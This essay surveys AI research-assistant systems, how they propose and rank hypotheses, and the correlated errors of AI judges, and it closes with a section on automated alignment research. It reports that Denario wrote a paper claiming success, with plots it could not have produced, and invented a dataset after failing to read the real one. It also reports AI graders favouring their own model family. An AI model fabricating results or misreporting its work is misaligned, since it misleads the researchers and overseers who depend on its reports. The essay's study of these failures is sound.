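arXiv's limit of two papers a month is generous for a person, but an AI system can propose research projects much faster than that. Denario, an open-source research assistant built from LLM agents, needs about 15 seconds for one, so it could propose 10,000 in less than two days. Whoever runs it then has the same problem as an arXiv moderator, because almost all the proposals have to go and nobody has time to study them.

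### How such systems work

*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system, Denario, comes up with a research project. A researcher gives Denario a text that describes a dataset or a problem. In its more careful mode, an agent called idea_maker proposes five projects and another, idea_hater, criticises them. The idea_maker agent improves two of the five, receives more criticism and picks one. This takes about four minutes and costs about $1.

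Next, a novelty agent searches a database of papers for earlier work on the idea. If repeated searches turn up nothing relevant, it classifies the idea as new. Other agents plan the analysis, write and run the code, plot the results and write the paper, and a final agent can review it. The researcher can step in at any stage or let Denario run from start to finish.

Google's Co-Scientist, one of the systems that checked Hsu's paper, puts more of its effort into ranking. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain that its agents propose hypotheses, review them and enter them in a tournament. A ranking agent compares hypotheses, partly through simulated debates, and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. In the standard chess formula,

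expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)),

so a hypothesis that is 200 points ahead should win about 76 per cent of its comparisons. Other agents rewrite hypotheses to improve them, and the tournament continues. Co-Scientist doesn't run experiments, so scientists decide which of the top hypotheses to test.

Edison Scientific's Kosmos starts from a dataset and a goal and runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, some agents analyse the data while others search the literature. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its final reports links to a paper or to the code behind it.

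### What evaluators found

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, trying to reproduce each one without seeing the code or paper behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that 79.4 per cent were accurate. The rate was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those from the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for those that combined the two into an interpretation. A new hypothesis is usually an interpretation, so the lowest figure is the most relevant here.

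Denario's developers had experts from their own team score its papers from 0 to 10, with 5 for a normal paper. The experts knew that an AI had written them. Three papers scored below 5, most scored above it, and some got 8 or 9. The developers call these scores highly subjective.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI reviewers, accepted one of the papers with the maximum score. The paper used a compression method borrowed from quantum physics to estimate two properties of the universe from simulated histories of merging dark matter. But its own comparison shows that simple features of each history gave slightly better estimates than this method. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) similarly concludes that review scores are not enough to evaluate AI-written papers.

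Denario also had some serious failures. After failing several times to generate structures for ring-shaped molecules, it wrote a paper that reported success and included plots. The team could not find the solutions, and the code had no numerical solver that could have produced them. Five papers on an open problem in pure mathematics contained no formal proofs. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), which some of Denario's developers co-wrote, reports that Denario succeeded in a controlled demonstration, where it identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", unphysical states with negative energy.

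Laboratory tests are better evidence than scores. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, and experts picked five from its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. When the researchers asked for candidates with no earlier evidence of working against this leukaemia, one of the three that experts selected had a clear effect. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the control cells, but less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the controls. Because experts chose what to test, these figures don't show how well Co-Scientist or the experts would have done alone.

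The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, writes papers on machine learning for about $15 each. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) points out that the most positive reviewers relied on the company's information without trying the system. The system's developers are more cautious in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), where they recommend treating its papers as hints for researchers to follow up. They also note that a workshop accepted one of the papers, but that such venues typically accept 60 to 80 per cent of submissions.

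### How ideas score before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much experts' ratings of research ideas change once the ideas have been carried out. The team took 24 ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts, all about language models, and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers scored the papers out of 10 without knowing where the ideas came from, and the team compared these scores with the ones experts had given the ideas alone, on the same scale.

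| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, but lower by the end. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more than the human ideas' scores. Early and final scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation for excitement about AI ideas was negative. Human experts gave the early scores, so replacing AI judges with people who only read the proposal would not be enough.

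The ideas came from a 2024 model and a field where an experiment takes weeks, so the drop could be smaller for newer models or different in physics. A more recent study of economics papers, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), also found ideas to be the larger weakness. AI-written papers scored 2.23 standard deviations below human ones on idea quality and 0.90 below on execution.

### Why ranking is the weak step

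Suppose a system generates 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 per cent are correct, and an AI judge passes 80 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge passes 80 of the 100 correct hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 14 per cent of the 575 that pass are correct. If a physicist needed a week to test each of these, testing them all would take 11 years.

If a second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first judge's, adding it leaves 64 correct hypotheses and about 25 wrong ones, so the correct share rises to about 72 per cent. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it removes no further hypotheses and the share stays at 14 per cent.

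Real judges are somewhere in between. If each wrongly passes a share p of the wrong hypotheses, the chance that both pass the same wrong one is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models had to choose the better of two replies to a prompt. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

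With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.56, the chance that both judges pass a wrong hypothesis is 0.029, almost 12 times the 0.0025 expected from independent judges. The table uses the same correlation for correct hypotheses that the judges reject.

| Second judge | Correct hypotheses left | Wrong hypotheses left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | 64 | 25 | 72% |
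| Weakly shared errors (ρ = 0.07) | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Strongly shared errors (ρ = 0.56) | 73 | 288 | 20% |
| Identical errors (ρ = 1) | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Judging a physics hypothesis is a different task from choosing between two replies, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion.

Hossain and colleagues found the value of 0.07 between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the 53 per cent in the table would require a judge that is both different and good. When they combined six leading models with five small ones, the majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

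Models may err together because developers train them on much of the same text and then adjust them in similar ways. If most papers on a subject share a questionable assumption, every model learns it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate or shared a developer or base architecture. In Hossain and colleagues' test, however, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with one another, and the experiment could not identify the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with another kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds also erred on the same cases.

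AI judges can also share a preference for AI-written work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a human expert and three LLMs each write a one-page plan for each of eight research projects. Four human reviewers, who didn't know who had written each plan, gave the human and AI plans almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human plans 3.59 and the AI plans 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 showed a similar gap. Both models preferred the AI plans for all eight projects, and neither favoured its own company's model. The gap was largest for clarity and smallest for how well the methods suited the goal.

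Nobody knows which of these plans would have worked, so the AI reviewers' scores may reflect merits that the humans missed. But the AI reviewers favored clear structure, which suggests that their scores partly reflected style, and an AI proposer writes bad ideas in the same style as good ones. More rounds in a tournament like Co-Scientist's would not fix this, because they would only measure the judge's preference more precisely. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the Elo ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

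### Checks before the test

A system can raise the share of its hypotheses that are correct by searching for earlier refutations before sending them to a judge. In the example above, suppose a search eliminated 8,000 of the 9,900 wrong hypotheses and none of the correct ones. The single judge would then pass 80 correct hypotheses and 95 wrong ones, so 46 per cent of the survivors would be correct instead of 14 per cent. The remaining wrong hypotheses might be harder to spot, which would reduce the gain.

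Denario's novelty search checks whether an idea is new, and an old, refuted idea in new words could pass. When Gottweis et al. gave Co-Scientist's reviewing agent access to web search, it stopped passing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. But agents still search poorly. You et al. found problems in how GPT-6 Astra handled the literature in 27 per cent of its failed runs on FrontierPhysics, often because it had missed the key papers. Even a perfect search would find little against a claim that specialists had ignored, such as the one in Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves.

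Before it looks at the data, the system should also write down what result would refute the hypothesis. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents working on problems mostly in chemistry and materials. In 53 per cent of the records they examined, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68 per cent, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent. The three models tested are now old. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the steps in the records, so the percentages are approximate.

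This behaviour can go unnoticed when the answer is correct. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changed the evidence in data-analysis tasks and checked whether the answers changed with it. Claude agents averaged 95 per cent accuracy by the usual measure but only 41 per cent when their answers also had to change with the evidence. They responded better to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the names of the genes, which suggests they had been relying on prior knowledge of the genes.

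*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) applies the idea to physics using simulated worlds with slightly altered laws. In one, gravity weakens as 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r², so doubling the distance leaves 20 per cent of the force instead of 25. An agent that has to record beforehand that 20 per cent would refute Newton's law can't easily dismiss that result later as noise.

Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that such rules are enough. The software around the model accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, and they conclude that developers must train the models themselves to reason better. But they compared only two general-purpose set-ups. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that makes an agent record each hypothesis, test, result and change of belief. Agents under the protocol revised their recorded beliefs both upward and downward,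 while an agent that only made plans never recorded a belief and updated it. This shows that a protocol can change what agents do, but not that it makes their conclusions more accurate.

Developers should also keep the system that proposes hypotheses separate from the one that checks them. When You et al. had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade work on FrontierPhysics, it graded models from its own family more leniently. By default, Denario uses an OpenAI model to propose ideas and a Claude model to criticise them. This is better than self-review, but probably not by much, because models from different companies share errors.

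A checker that recalculates the result without seeing the original code is more independent than one that only reviews the code, because a reviewer might accept whatever assumptions are in it. Denario's developers used this kind of check on one astrophysics paper. An expert read the paper, wrote new code and got very similar numbers.

### Checks after the test

The system should record every step, including failed attempts. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a striking result came from the first analysis or the twentieth. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so a system that reports only its best run will usually report a false positive.

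*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists this kind of selection among four ways AI scientist systems can go wrong, along with choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into the analysis and misusing measures of success. Luo and colleagues found several of these faults in two well-known open-source systems. They recommend that journals require the records of AI-generated research along with the paper.

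Denario's fabricated paper on ring-shaped molecules shows why. The plots looked successful, and the team discovered the problem only by looking for the solutions and the code. Denario has also sometimes invented a dataset so it could continue after failing to read the real one. Its developers now usually tell it not to create dummy data, but a complete record would let a reader check whether it did.

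When a system reports how confident it is, somebody should have tested that confidence. About 90 per cent of the claims it rates as 90 per cent certain should turn out to be true. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues for testing confidence claim by claim, because a system can answer benchmark questions well and still be overconfident about hypotheses that nobody has replicated.

Such tests need many checked claims. The percentages for Kosmos fit 11 accurate interpretations out of 19, so the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower than 57.9 per cent. To estimate it to within 5 points, evaluators would have to check about 370 interpretations. But even a rough figure would be useful, because readers would learn more from a note that about four in ten of a system's past interpretations had failed a check than from the word "likely".

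The evaluation should use new results where possible, since a model may have learned old ones in training. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends judging AI systems on their future discoveries. It cites CASP, a long-running test in which researchers predict protein structures that are not yet public. Physicists could similarly record a system's predictions before an experiment releases its data.

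Finally, a system should produce no more hypotheses than people can check. In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, suppose a laboratory can test only 50 of those that pass screening. It would find about 7 correct ones if a single judge did the screening, 10 if two judges with strongly shared errors did, and 36 if two independent judges did. Generating another 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality would not change these numbers, because the laboratory could still test only 50, so the money would be better spent on a better check.

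### Fringe and AI-written papers as source material

Hypothesis-generating systems use published papers both as training data and as sources their agents look up while they work. Collins and colleagues' test with the viXra papers showed how badly crank papers can distort the answers of a chatbot that relies on them. Developers can remove a crank paper from an agent's search index, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

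AI-written papers also create a problem because later work can cite their errors as evidence. *Dead Science Walking* describes how several AI systems could draw on the same biased literature and partly confirm the same false hypothesis. Later systems would then cite those outputs as if they were independent. Some faulty AI text has already passed review. The paper reports that the detection company GPTZero counted 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

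Repetition can make a weak hypothesis look almost certain. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent chance of being true and each independent supporting paper triples the odds. One paper raises the chance to about 3 per cent. Ten independent papers would raise it to 99.8 per cent. But if the other nine only repeat the first, the chance is still about 3 per cent, and a system that counts all ten would wrongly put it at 99.8 per cent.

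Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues worry that somebody could deliberately flood the literature with papers that support a political or commercial claim, and so influence later models. They also expect AI-driven research to favour conclusions that agree with the models' training data, which could make science more uniform. They suggest that authors clearly label papers written by agents, so that developers can account for this when choosing training data.

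But labels depend on honest authors. A better rule for retrieval would be to trace each claim to the measurement or calculation it rests on and count that source only once. Kosmos's links to code and papers make this tracing possible.

### AI-run research on AI alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A leading proposal is to have AI agents do more of this research as they improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

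They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones that depend on judgement. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while estimating the probability that the next AI model is secretly pursuing its own goals is a fuzzy one. No experiment can settle that estimate directly, because developers can't safely give the model an opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does. Developers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much those reveal about the model's behaviour in the real world.

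This resembles the problem with theories of quantum gravity, which can agree with every available measurement and still be wrong. The calculation on shared errors also applies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents that each suggest the next model is safe. The papers look reassuring if treated as independent, but if they rely on the same mistaken assumption, all ten fail. The agents may also have the same weights and training data. And because developers train them to win human approval, the errors left in their work are likely to be ones human reviewers miss.

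Physics has usually recovered from such errors because experiments eventually exposed them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory forced them to give it up. A developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment, however, may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

The usual reply is that checking is easier than generating, so people can safely use research that they could not have done themselves. Finding the factors of a large number may take a long search, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, and Lean can check a proof that no person has fully understood. Some evidence supports this view where success is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures that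 benchmarks or automated audits can detect, but it warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

The reply is weakest in cases like Hsu's paper. A short calculation would have exposed the paper's mistake, but nobody thought to do it before publication. Checking is often easy only for someone who already knows what to check. When most of the candidates are wrong, checking also has to be very reliable, or many wrong hypotheses will get through, like the 495 that pass the first judge.

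Dividing a hard question into smaller ones can make checking easier. For example, two AI systems can debate the question until they reach a single disputed point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still require judgement, and existing methods don't handle shared errors well when they combine the answers. They propose measuring how well the checking works. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.
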